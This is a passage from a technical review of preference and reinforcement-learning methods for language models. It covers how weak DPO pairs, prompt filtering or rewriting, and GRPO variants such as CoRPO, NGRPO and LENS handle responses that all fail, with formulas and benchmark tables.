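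Filtering an ordinary dataset should give a smaller gain, because most of its pairs aren't in the lowest group. When He and colleagues improved a dataset step by step, selecting for higher scores raised the average over five benchmarks from 42.6 to 44.0.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a theoretical reason to care about the chosen response. They first argue that DPO can't make an excellent response more likely if that response never appears in the data. This is formally true only if training adjusts each response's probability separately. Real language models share parameters between responses, so a preference for three bold headings over two could teach a model to write many more than three. Still, the DPO loss has no term that directly raises the probability of an unseen response.

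Their second result describes the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. Then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the trained policy reproduces the chosen responses, so it can't be better than its data. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve.

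They also tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst, and the researchers trained on different combinations of these responses. These results use about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge and corrects for answer length, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and GSM8K consists of school math problems.

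| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 76.0 | 79.0 |

Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen response raised AlpacaEval 2 scores a lot, while changing the rejected response made less difference. Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two, so they ran a further test with nearly equal gaps. Training on pairs with higher-quality chosen responses still raised scores by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When the chosen responses were identical, a larger gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

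The table also shows that weak pairs can be far better than none, since training on the two lowest-ranked responses doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score. The results were worse with a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, where the low/worst pairs raised AlpacaEval 2 only from 12.7 to 15.2 and lowered IFEval from 74.3 to 66.5. The best/worst pairs lowered IFEval by only two points. So weak pairs sometimes do real damage, and a developer needs to check more than one benchmark to notice it.

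### The case for keeping them

Geng and colleagues ran two controls for the bold-heading experiment, which supported their hypothesis that a model can learn from the difference between two weak responses. Training the model to prefer two headings over three cut the number of headings from 5.9 to 1.1, while pairing responses with three headings each left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The change therefore came from the direction of the preference, not from a general effect of DPO.

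Another controlled experiment tested general quality. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to prefer its own responses over those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama, so the chosen responses were no better than the model's usual output. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Imitating the same chosen responses instead lowered it to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the controls moved in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

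The larger test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT and the prompts from Tülu 3, an open training recipe. The original Tülu 3 preference data contains responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o chose the best ones at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one, without checking which was better.

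| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The best weak dataset scored 0.4 points higher than the original. The method also worked on a second model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where it scored 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own preference data.

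The Qwen 3B model that wrote the chosen responses is weak only on average. Its average score of 57.5 was about the same as that of the model being trained, but it did better on seven of the 11 benchmarks, including competition math, where it scored 63.1 against 31.2. Some of the improvement may therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. Instruction following is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because training raised the model's IFEval score from 71.3 to 78.6 although Qwen 3B scored only 64.0. The Qwen 1.5B dataset also helped, even though its teacher scored 11.4 points lower on average than the model being trained.

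When a pair comes from two different models, the preferred response can also be better overall but less safe. The score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on pairs that preferred Qwen 3B's responses to Qwen 1.5B's, compared with 79.1 after training on the Tülu 3 data. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B.

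### How two weak teachers can help a better student

The formula from Pan and colleagues also shows how a model can improve on its data. The ratio of chosen to rejected matters, so a correct answer can gain probability even if it is rare among the chosen responses, as long as it is rarer still among the rejected ones. Suppose a model solves a routing puzzle as follows, with $\beta = 1$:

| Route length | Reference model | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | After DPO |
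|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 10% | 5% | 1% | 33% |
| 5 | 30% | 60% | 24% | 49% |
| 8 | 60% | 35% | 75% | 18% |

Imitating the chosen responses would halve the model's accuracy to 5 percent, but DPO more than triples it. If the correct route never appeared in either column, the ratio would be 0/0, so the formula would not determine that route's probability. The model would then have to generalize from the preference for shorter routes.

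Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. They represent the student by a vector $\theta_0$, the two teachers by $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, and a perfect classifier by $\theta^*$. A model's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. Training makes the first teacher's labels more likely and the second teacher's less likely, which on average moves the student in the direction

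$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with $\theta^*$. The part of $v$ that points toward $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, however bad both are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. Training helps, at least at first, if

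$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, (e_0 \cdot e_v)$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's unit vector and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The right side is large when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular to one another, so the right side is usually close to zero. With a student that is 80 percent accurate, teachers at 70 and 60 percent, and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs can improve the student.

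The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. If the errors of all three models are unrelated, the student's accuracy in this example peaks at about 80.2 percent. Further training moves the student toward $v$, which is only 57 percent accurate, so the developer has to stop early. Teachers that make the same mistakes give a cleaner signal, because shared errors cancel in the difference. This might help explain why pairing two models from the same family works, but that is a guess. The assumption of random errors is also doubtful for language models, because the teachers and the student learn from similar text and may share misconceptions.

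### Why the studies disagree

All three main studies trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO, so neither the starting model nor the algorithm explains the disagreement, though their designs differ in other ways.

| | He and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chosen responses | Scored 6 or less, against an average of 6.69 for the starting model | Ranked low among five responses | Written by models equal to the starting model or up to 11.4 points worse |
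| Gap | Matched across groups | Nearly matched in the main test | Depends on the two models paired |
| Chat benchmarks with an AI judge | 4 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 11 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how good the chosen responses were relative to the model. In He and colleagues' test, the chosen responses in the lowest group scored below the starting model's average. Geng and colleagues got their best result, a gain of 6.2 points, with a teacher about as good as the student. When they used the much weaker Qwen 1.5B instead, the gain shrank to 2.1 points, less than the gap between the responses would have predicted. Both studies found that pairs become less useful when the chosen response is clearly worse than what the model already writes.

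The three studies still differ on whether it helps to use chosen responses better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing responses from Qwen models of different sizes. Once the chosen responses were as good as those of the model being trained, improving them further added little. Datasets that paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with responses from either of the next two sizes down made the trained model worse, perhaps because DPO lowered the probability of both responses when both were better than the model's own. The other two studies found that better chosen responses kept helping.

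The choice of benchmarks probably explains some of this. Switching from Qwen 1.5B to Qwen 3B as the source of chosen responses raised AlpacaEval 2 by 20.3 points, which accounted for 45 percent of the improvement in the 11-benchmark average. Pan and colleagues also found that going from low to best chosen responses added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1.1 on GSM8K. An average dominated by chat benchmarks will therefore make the quality of the chosen response look more important. The amount of data might matter too, since Geng and colleagues had about 265,000 weak pairs available and He and colleagues trained on 30,000. Nobody has tested whether more data makes up for weaker pairs.

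Findings about the gap are harder to reconcile. He and colleagues got the best results with gaps of 2 or 3 points, which beat a gap of 1 by 1.29 points and gaps of 4 or more by 5.42. Geng and colleagues found that performance rose until the average gap reached about 0.55 on a scale from 1 to 5, then leveled off. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues report that some earlier studies favor large gaps and others small ones. The gap sizes also can't be compared directly, because the average gap between two models can be small even when many pairs have large gaps in opposite directions.

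The preference labels may also be less reliable when both responses are poor. Yao and colleagues asked language models which of two wrong answers was less wrong. Accuracy averaged 55.3 percent across the methods they tried, barely better than guessing. The best method had GPT-4o score the answers and kept only the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps, which raised accuracy to 70.9 percent. By comparison, GPT-4o's judgments matched Geng and colleagues' rule, which prefers the larger model's answer, in 80.5 percent of pairs. Unreliable labels might explain the poor results of weak pairs, but this remains a conjecture because Yao and colleagues found no significant relationship between label accuracy and the gain in correct answers.

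The pairs that Geng and colleagues call weak are usually not failures. GPT-4o gave the chosen responses in their best dataset an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original Tülu 3 data. Their study shows that a developer doesn't need excellent responses, but it provides little evidence about pairs in which both responses are wrong. Yao and colleagues provide better evidence on those. They found that wrong-only pairs helped less than pairs with a correct answer. Mixing the two kinds 50:50 made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, but accuracy was generally highest without the wrong-only pairs.

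A developer with plenty of good pairs for the same kind of task has reason to discard pairs in which both responses fail. If those are the only pairs available, training on the ones with a clear gap in quality is usually better than not training at all.

### Removing or rewriting the prompt

Sometimes every response is poor because the request makes no sense. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, propose identifying such prompts from their responses. They assume that an unclear prompt leads to poor responses and large differences between them, since the model has to guess what the user wants. Their filter keeps a prompt only if the rejected response scores high enough and is long enough, and the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses is small enough. They chose the three thresholds by experiment.

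Yu and colleagues tested the filter on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots that includes nonsensical text and messages without a clear question. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The filter improved results by 9.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.7 percent on Arena Hard compared with training on unfiltered prompts. They also had the model write new prompts in the style of those that passed the filter, which raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 57.8 to 60.2 but slightly lowered the Arena Hard score.

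He and colleagues filtered prompts by how much the scores of different models' responses vary, and found that keeping those with low variation works better. But this rule doesn't screen out prompts on which every model fails. If five responses all score 2 out of 9, the variance is zero and the prompt passes.

A developer can rewrite a bad prompt instead of removing it. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) had a model write two responses to each prompt. If the lower-scoring one fell below a threshold, GPT-4o rated the prompt on seven criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and rewrote it. The model then answered again, for up to three rounds. The researchers compared this method with other remedies on 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using DPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

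| Treatment of the data | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 11.90 |
| Remove prompts by reward | 9.00 |
| Remove prompts with Yu and colleagues' filter | 8.63 |
| Rewrite the responses | 11.81 |
| Rewrite the prompts | 18.78 |

On UltraFeedback, both kinds of filtering did worse than not filtering, which contradicts the gains on WildChat. The most likely reason is that WildChat contains raw user messages, while UltraFeedback draws on existing instruction datasets, so it has less low-quality data to remove and filtering mostly shrinks it. The experiments also started from different models, and nobody has varied the dataset and the starting model separately.

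The benefit of rewriting prompts may be smaller than the table suggests. The same reward model picked the prompts to rewrite and labeled the preferences. When a different reward model supplied the labels, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 6.9 points to 2.2. In a test that rewrote every prompt once, using GPT-4o without the seven criteria produced more than half of the total gain, so much of the benefit came from having a strong model rewrite the prompts. With SimPO, a variant of DPO, rewriting too many prompts reduced performance, possibly because it made the responses less diverse.

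Rewriting the prompts is cheap, at about $0.0026 each, or $83 to rewrite all 32,000 once. But it can change the task. Human raters judged that only 88.4 percent of the rewritten prompts kept the original intent. Rewriting also can't help when a prompt is clear but difficult. The routing puzzle already states every distance, so a model that can't find the shortest path will probably still fail on a reworded version.

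### Supplying a better response

If a prompt is clear but difficult, a stronger model or an annotator can write a good response to use as the chosen one, with a poor response from the original model as the rejected one. This keeps the prompt in the dataset.

Experiments with stronger models have given conflicting results. Pan and colleagues always used the best available response as the chosen one and fresh samples from the model being trained as the rejected ones. They prove that when $\beta$ is small, this is almost the same as imitating the chosen responses with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, up from 12.7 before training, so a developer who has good responses may get most of the benefit by simply imitating them.

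He and colleagues tried something similar, taking all the chosen responses from other models and all the rejected ones from Tülu-3-8B-SFT itself. The trained model averaged 15.9 over three benchmarks, compared with 16.9 before training and 29.4 when either source could supply the better response. They suggest that the model learned to recognize which model wrote a response instead of what made it good, and that DPO suppressed the model's own way of writing. One difference is that Pan and colleagues kept replacing the rejected responses as the model changed, which may have prevented training from repeatedly penalizing the same old outputs, though this explanation is untested.

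It therefore seems safer to supply better responses for only some prompts, so that the source doesn't reveal which response is preferred. Revising the model's own response also makes the preferred and rejected responses more alike, but it doesn't reliably improve training either. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that revisions helped with an anchored loss but hurt with plain DPO, and Lee and colleagues saw no gain from rewriting responses.

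None of these experiments isolates the effect of having annotators write or edit the better response. Geng and colleagues suggest light human edits to weak responses as a future source of pairs. An annotator who fixes one wrong step in a proof would produce a pair that differs only in that step, but the annotator must be able to find the mistake.

### The cost of dropping hard prompts

A filter that uses only response quality can't distinguish confusing prompts from difficult ones. Removing confusing prompts does little harm, but the model has the most to learn from difficult ones. Suppose 20 percent of a dataset is hard coding tasks and the rest is ordinary chat. If the filter removes 70 percent of the coding prompts and 10 percent of the chat prompts, the share of coding falls to under 8 percent.

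There is a reasonable case for accepting this. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) find that preference examples that are too difficult exceed a model's capacity and hinder training. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, reports that the hard prompts its method often skipped had low or zero success across the samples, and notes that this limits their value for training. High-scoring pairs also gave He and colleagues their largest gain on Arena Hard, so training on good responses can improve performance on difficult requests.

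A prompt that is too hard today may be useful once the model has improved, so a developer who permanently deletes it may lose useful training data. Selecting prompts also helps some models more than others. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), it helped only two of the six models trained with reinforcement learning on math problems.

Whether a prompt looks hopeless also depends on how many responses the developer samples. If the model succeeds 5 percent of the time, two samples will both fail in 90 percent of cases, but 64 samples will all fail in only 4 percent. Drawing more samples can therefore produce a good chosen response without help from a stronger model. But it can also cause a strict threshold on the worst response to remove prompts that the model nearly always answers well. If the model fails only 5 percent of the time, the worst of 64 responses will still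 be a failure in 96 percent of cases.

Before discarding any pairs, a developer can sample more responses to the suspect prompts and have someone read a few of the prompts to check whether they make sense. If a prompt is clear but every response still fails, the developer can set it aside for a later round of training or for an expert to answer.

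## When every sample in a reinforcement learning group fails

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so a developer can look for weak pairs before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and prompts it can't yet answer keep producing failures. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training on math and code, a group of samples that all fail provides no learning signal if rewards are pass-or-fail, but graded rewards cause the method to reinforce the least bad failure.

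### From samples to an update

Each step starts with one prompt, to which the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, often 8 or 16. A reward function gives each response $y_i$ a number $r_i$. For a math problem, this can be a program that compares the final answer with the known one. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

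A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which serves as the *baseline*. Older methods such as PPO train a second network to predict the baseline, which uses extra memory and computing time.

Training maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

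where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clipping stops the push on a token once its probability has moved by a fraction $\epsilon$, such as 20 percent, in the intended direction. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a correct step in a wrong answer.

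If rewards are pass-or-fail and $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the formula simplifies to

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

When 8 of 16 responses are correct, each correct response gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. When only one is correct, it gets +3.87 and the wrong ones get −0.26 each.

### Two kinds of failed group

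When all 16 responses fail a pass-or-fail test, every reward equals the mean. The standard deviation is zero, but implementations typically add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, so all 16 advantages are zero. The developer has generated 16 responses without changing the policy.

Graded rewards lead to a different problem. Suppose four responses all fail and get rewards of (−2, −2, −1, −2). The mean is −1.75, so the advantages before scaling are (−0.25, −0.25, +0.75, −0.25), and training makes the third response more likely although it is wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, turns these into −0.58 and +1.73. A group with one correct response out of four gets the same advantages, so GRPO reinforces the better failure as strongly as it would a correct response.

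The constant cancels here as it did in the first section, because adding the same number to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. If the reward in the routing puzzle is minus the number of units by which a route is too long, wrong routes of length 5, 6, 7 and 8 have advantages of +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 before scaling. DPO on all six pairs pushed these four routes in the same proportions.

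GRPO draws new samples after each update, which gives it a protection that DPO on fixed pairs lacks. Suppose the policy has learned to write the length-5 route, and then one of its four samples is the correct route. The rewards are (−1, −1, −1, 0), so the length-5 route now gets an advantage of −0.25. Reinforcing a better failure can therefore be a temporary step toward success. But it can also make the length-5 route so likely that the policy hardly ever samples anything else.

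In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at a representative batch from early in a GRPO run with graded rewards and found that 18 percent of the samples were failures with a positive advantage.

### How often whole groups fail

In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on math problems, sampling a group of 16 responses to each problem. Nearly 45 percent of the groups had no correct answer early in training, and about 35 percent had none at the end.

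If each sample succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $G$ samples in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For $G = 16$, this is 44 percent when $p = 5$ percent and 85 percent when $p = 1$ percent. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that the true chance of finding a correct answer is lower than independence implies, because samples from one policy tend to fail in similar ways. They describe hard questions as limited by discovery, because training can't reinforce a correct answer until the policy has written one.

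Counting groups with no correct answer can also understate how often the model fails to solve the problem. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a lone correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87 even if the model guessed it. In the MATH training set, about a quarter of the answers are whole numbers from −10 to 10. A model that guessed at random in that range would get these problems right 4.8 percent of the time, and 54 percent of its groups of 16 would contain at least one correct guess. GRPO would then strongly reinforce whatever reasoning came before the guess.

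SignBalance, an alternative to GRPO, gives every correct response the same advantage and splits a penalty equal to the total of those advantages among the wrong responses. A single correct response among 16 then counts about a quarter as much as in GRPO. A half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained with SignBalance averaged 36.6 percent over eight math benchmarks, compared with 34.2 percent with GRPO. GRPO did better on MATH-500 (56.6 to 53.6), where a guess is usually less likely to succeed than on a multiple-choice test. SignBalance doesn't help when every response in a group is wrong, because the total penalty is then zero.

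### Skipping failed groups or sampling again

The easiest remedy is to leave failed groups out. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, so every group it trains on provides some signal. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DAPO beat plain GRPO on all three math benchmarks, using a summary score that covers 1 to 256 attempts per problem. DAPO also differs from GRPO in other ways, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement.

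Skipping groups biases the advantages computed from those that remain. Suppose a prompt has a true success rate of 5 percent and each group has 8 samples. Any group that the filter keeps has at least one correct answer, so its mean reward is at least 0.125. A correct answer's advantage is then at most 0.875 before scaling, but would be 0.95 if measured against the true success rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, among the kept groups, correct answers to hard prompts get too little reinforcement on average and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. The paper corrects for this by giving hard prompts more weight, and reports consistent gains on five math benchmarks.

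The same calculation gives a reason to use failed groups. Every wrong answer in a failed group would have an advantage of −0.05 if measured against the true success rate, but GRPO gives it zero. The errors cancel when averaged over all groups, including the failed ones, so Yang and colleagues' result applies to the kept groups and doesn't mean that GRPO's baseline is biased overall.

A developer can also draw more samples. At a success rate of 1 percent, the policy needs 100 samples on average to find its first correct answer, which takes a lot of compute for one prompt. Zhou and colleagues therefore spend the extra samples on questions that are hard but solvable. They give each question a value based on how often the group failed and how confident the model was, then draw new groups for the highest-valued questions. The policy trains less on extremely hard questions as a result, much as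 it does when a developer filters preference pairs by quality.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way improved from 30.6 to 71.5 percent accuracy on MATH500. The first score is from before any reinforcement learning, so the gain greatly overstates what the resampling contributed, but the paper also reports better accuracy than GRPO and other methods.

### Raising the baseline to a correctness threshold

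CoRPO, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, changes only the baseline. It uses the group's mean or a fixed correctness threshold $R_{\min}$, whichever is higher:

$$A_i = r_i - \max\big(R_{\min},\ \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big)$$

With a threshold of 0, the rewards (−2, −2, −1, −2) become advantages of (−2, −2, −1, −2). The least bad response still gets the smallest penalty, but training no longer reinforces any of the responses. Once the group's mean reward passes the threshold, CoRPO works like GRPO and compares acceptable responses with one another.

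The table compares the two with NGRPO, a method that adds an imaginary perfect sample (here with a reward of 1). All advantages shown are unscaled.

| Method | Rewards (−2, −2, −1, −2) | Rewards (−2, −2, −2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.25, −0.25, +0.75, −0.25 | 0 for each |
| CoRPO, threshold 0 | −2, −2, −1, −2 | −2 for each |
| NGRPO, maximum reward 1 | −0.8, −0.8, +0.2, −0.8 | −0.6 for each |

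CoRPO also gives a rare success a smaller advantage than GRPO does. If the third response were correct and had a reward of 0.5, its advantage would be +1.875 in GRPO but only +0.5 in CoRPO, while the advantage of each of the three failures would fall from −0.625 to −2. A policy that seldom succeeds therefore learns mostly from penalties with CoRPO.

Garg and colleagues tested this on verifiers, models that judge other models' answers, so the results may not carry over to a general assistant. They trained Qwen3-8B to rate two answers to a question, one correct and one incorrect, each on a scale from −2 (surely wrong) to 2 (surely right). The reward was positive if the correct answer got the higher rating, and most negative if the model confidently preferred the wrong one. They trained one set of models on code and another on math, then tested each on both subjects. The table shows accuracy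 averaged over 16 attempts, and the share of questions the model got right at least once in those attempts.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average, GRPO | Average, CoRPO | Once in 16, GRPO | Once in 16, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1 | 65.5 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| Code | Math | 60.2 | 61.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| Math | Math | 63.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Math | Code | 47.0 | 47.2 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

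GRPO did better on the subject used for training, and CoRPO did better on the other subject. Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO learns more transferable reasoning, but the evidence is weak. CoRPO's leads in the "once in 16" columns amount to about two of the 157 math questions and one of the 196 coding questions in the test sets.

CoRPO also learned more slowly at first. Halfway through training on code, GRPO solved 87.0 percent of the hard coding questions at least once in 16 attempts, and CoRPO solved 75.6 percent. By the end, GRPO solved 81.7 percent and CoRPO 80.9 percent. This fits the idea that reinforcing the better failed responses can help early on, though CoRPO's weaker reward for rare successes could also explain the slower start.

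The experiment doesn't test groups in which every sample fails equally badly, because Garg and colleagues discarded groups with identical rewards before training. CoRPO's formula would penalize every sample in such a group.

### Adding an imaginary perfect sample

NGRPO was built for those groups. Nan and colleagues pretend that each group contains one more sample with the maximum reward $r_{\max}$, and compute the mean $\mu'$ and standard deviation $\sigma'$ over all $G+1$ rewards:

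$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

When all $G$ real samples fail a pass-or-fail test, each gets an advantage of $-1/\sqrt{G}$, which is −0.35 for a group of 8. If one of the 8 is correct, its advantage falls from +2.65 to +1.87, and the advantage of each wrong answer falls from −0.38 to −0.53. The effect shrinks as the policy improves.

With graded rewards, NGRPO can still reinforce a failure. In the table above, the least bad response gets +0.2 because the imaginary sample raises the mean only to −1.2.

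The advantages of the real samples now add up to less than zero, which pushes probability away from what the policy currently writes. To limit this, Nan and colleagues clip the two directions differently, so the push on a token stops once its probability has fallen by 16 percent or risen by 24 percent. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset and compared NGRPO with four other methods. One of them, PSR-NSR, gives every correct answer an advantage of +0.1 and every wrong one −1. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

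| Method | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts | AMC23, one attempt | MATH500, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.8 | 46.7 | 59.6 | 76.9 |
| GRPO | 10.0 | 53.3 | 59.9 | 76.2 |
| DAPO | 10.0 | 53.3 | 59.7 | 76.0 |
| PSR-NSR | 9.3 | 50.0 | 62.1 | 75.9 |
| NGRPO | 10.9 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 76.7 |

NGRPO beat GRPO in every column, but PPO and PSR-NSR each beat NGRPO in one column. The largest gap, 60.0 against 53.3 percent on AIME 2025, is a difference of two problems because the test has only 30.

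Most of NGRPO's improvement over GRPO came from the imaginary sample's effect on mixed groups and from the clipping. On AIME 2025, GRPO's summary score over all numbers of attempts was 28.3. NGRPO scored 30.5 when it skipped the failed groups and 31.3 when it kept them, so the failed groups contributed about a quarter of the gain. On AMC23 they contributed about a third.

Stronger penalties can do harm. Using four imaginary perfect samples instead of one lowered the AIME score to 28.9, nearly back to GRPO's level. Nan and colleagues also show a run with PSR-NSR's fixed penalties in which training collapsed. Wrong answers rose sharply, and the model fully solved fewer and fewer questions.

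### Penalizing confident mistakes more

Feng and colleagues don't treat all failures alike. Their method, LENS, gives a larger penalty to a wrong answer that the policy was more likely to write. They start by imagining an ideal policy that spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers. For such a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$ divided by a constant $D$ equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. So $\pi/D$ can serve as a prediction that an answer is correct, and training can fit that prediction to the observed results. The loss for a wrong answer is $-\log(1 - \pi/D)$, and its slope with respect to $\log \pi$ is

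$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{D - \pi(y \mid x)}$$

which grows with the policy's confidence.

A long answer has a tiny probability as a whole, so in practice LENS uses $c_i$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The right $D$ is unknown for a failed group, so LENS sets it to twice the largest $c_i$. The reward for a failure becomes

$$\tilde r_i = -\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{c_i}{D - c_i}$$

Suppose four wrong answers have average token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Then $D = 1.8$ and the rewards are −0.250, −0.200, −0.159 and −0.125. For failed groups, LENS subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives −0.066, −0.016, +0.024 and +0.059. It then multiplies the group's contribution by 0.25, because confidence is a weaker signal than a verified result.

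So the two least confident mistakes end up with positive advantages. After centering, the method moves probability from more confident mistakes to less confident ones, although Feng and colleagues describe it as a penalty on failures. That may help the policy explore, but confidence doesn't show which mistake is closer to correct. If the policy wrote the length-8 route with less confidence than the length-5 route, LENS would reinforce the worse route.

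LENS beat GRPO with both models and both training sets tested. After training on the MATH and DAPO problem sets, the 8-billion-parameter Llama solved 56.6 percent of the MATH test problems in one attempt with LENS and 54.1 percent with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen solved 68.6 percent with LENS and 67.1 percent with GRPO. These figures average two runs. The gains were similar with 16 attempts, at 2.6 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen.

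A further test with Llama on the other training set changed the rewards in one kind of group at a time:

| Where LENS changed the rewards | Solved in one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (GRPO) | 56.9 |
| Mixed groups only | 57.4 |
| Failed groups only | 58.1 |
| Both | 58.6 |

Changing only the failed groups gave 1.3 of the 1.8 points. This is the most direct evidence that models can learn something useful from failed groups, though each figure comes from one run and the smaller differences could be due to chance. None of these experiments compares CoRPO, NGRPO and LENS with one another.

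### What penalties do to good responses

A penalty, like a thumbs-down label, doesn't specify what the policy should write instead. It can also lower the probability of good responses that share steps with the bad one. For example, a wrong solution to a math problem often begins with the same correct steps as a right one, and GRPO penalizes every token in the wrong solution equally, including those steps.

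Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each question, they took a fresh copy of a model, drew eight responses, made one GRPO update and checked how the probability of each correct response had changed. Some probabilities hardly rose, and others fell. When the researchers removed the penalties and kept only the positive updates, many of those probabilities rose several times as much.

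In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many primes below 30 are odd. The wrong response lists the primes correctly and takes the right approach, but leaves out 29 when counting the odd ones and answers 8 instead of 9. Penalizing the whole response also penalizes words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which the correct response also uses.

Removing all penalties is still a bad idea, since it lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model's average over five benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8. Deng and colleagues got better results by weakening the penalty only on tokens whose internal representations closely resembled those in the correct responses. This raised the average from 41.1 to 41.9 for the same model and from 33.9 to 36.3 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The method needs at least one correct response in the group for comparison, so it can't work when every response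 fails. The researchers excluded such groups from their measurements.

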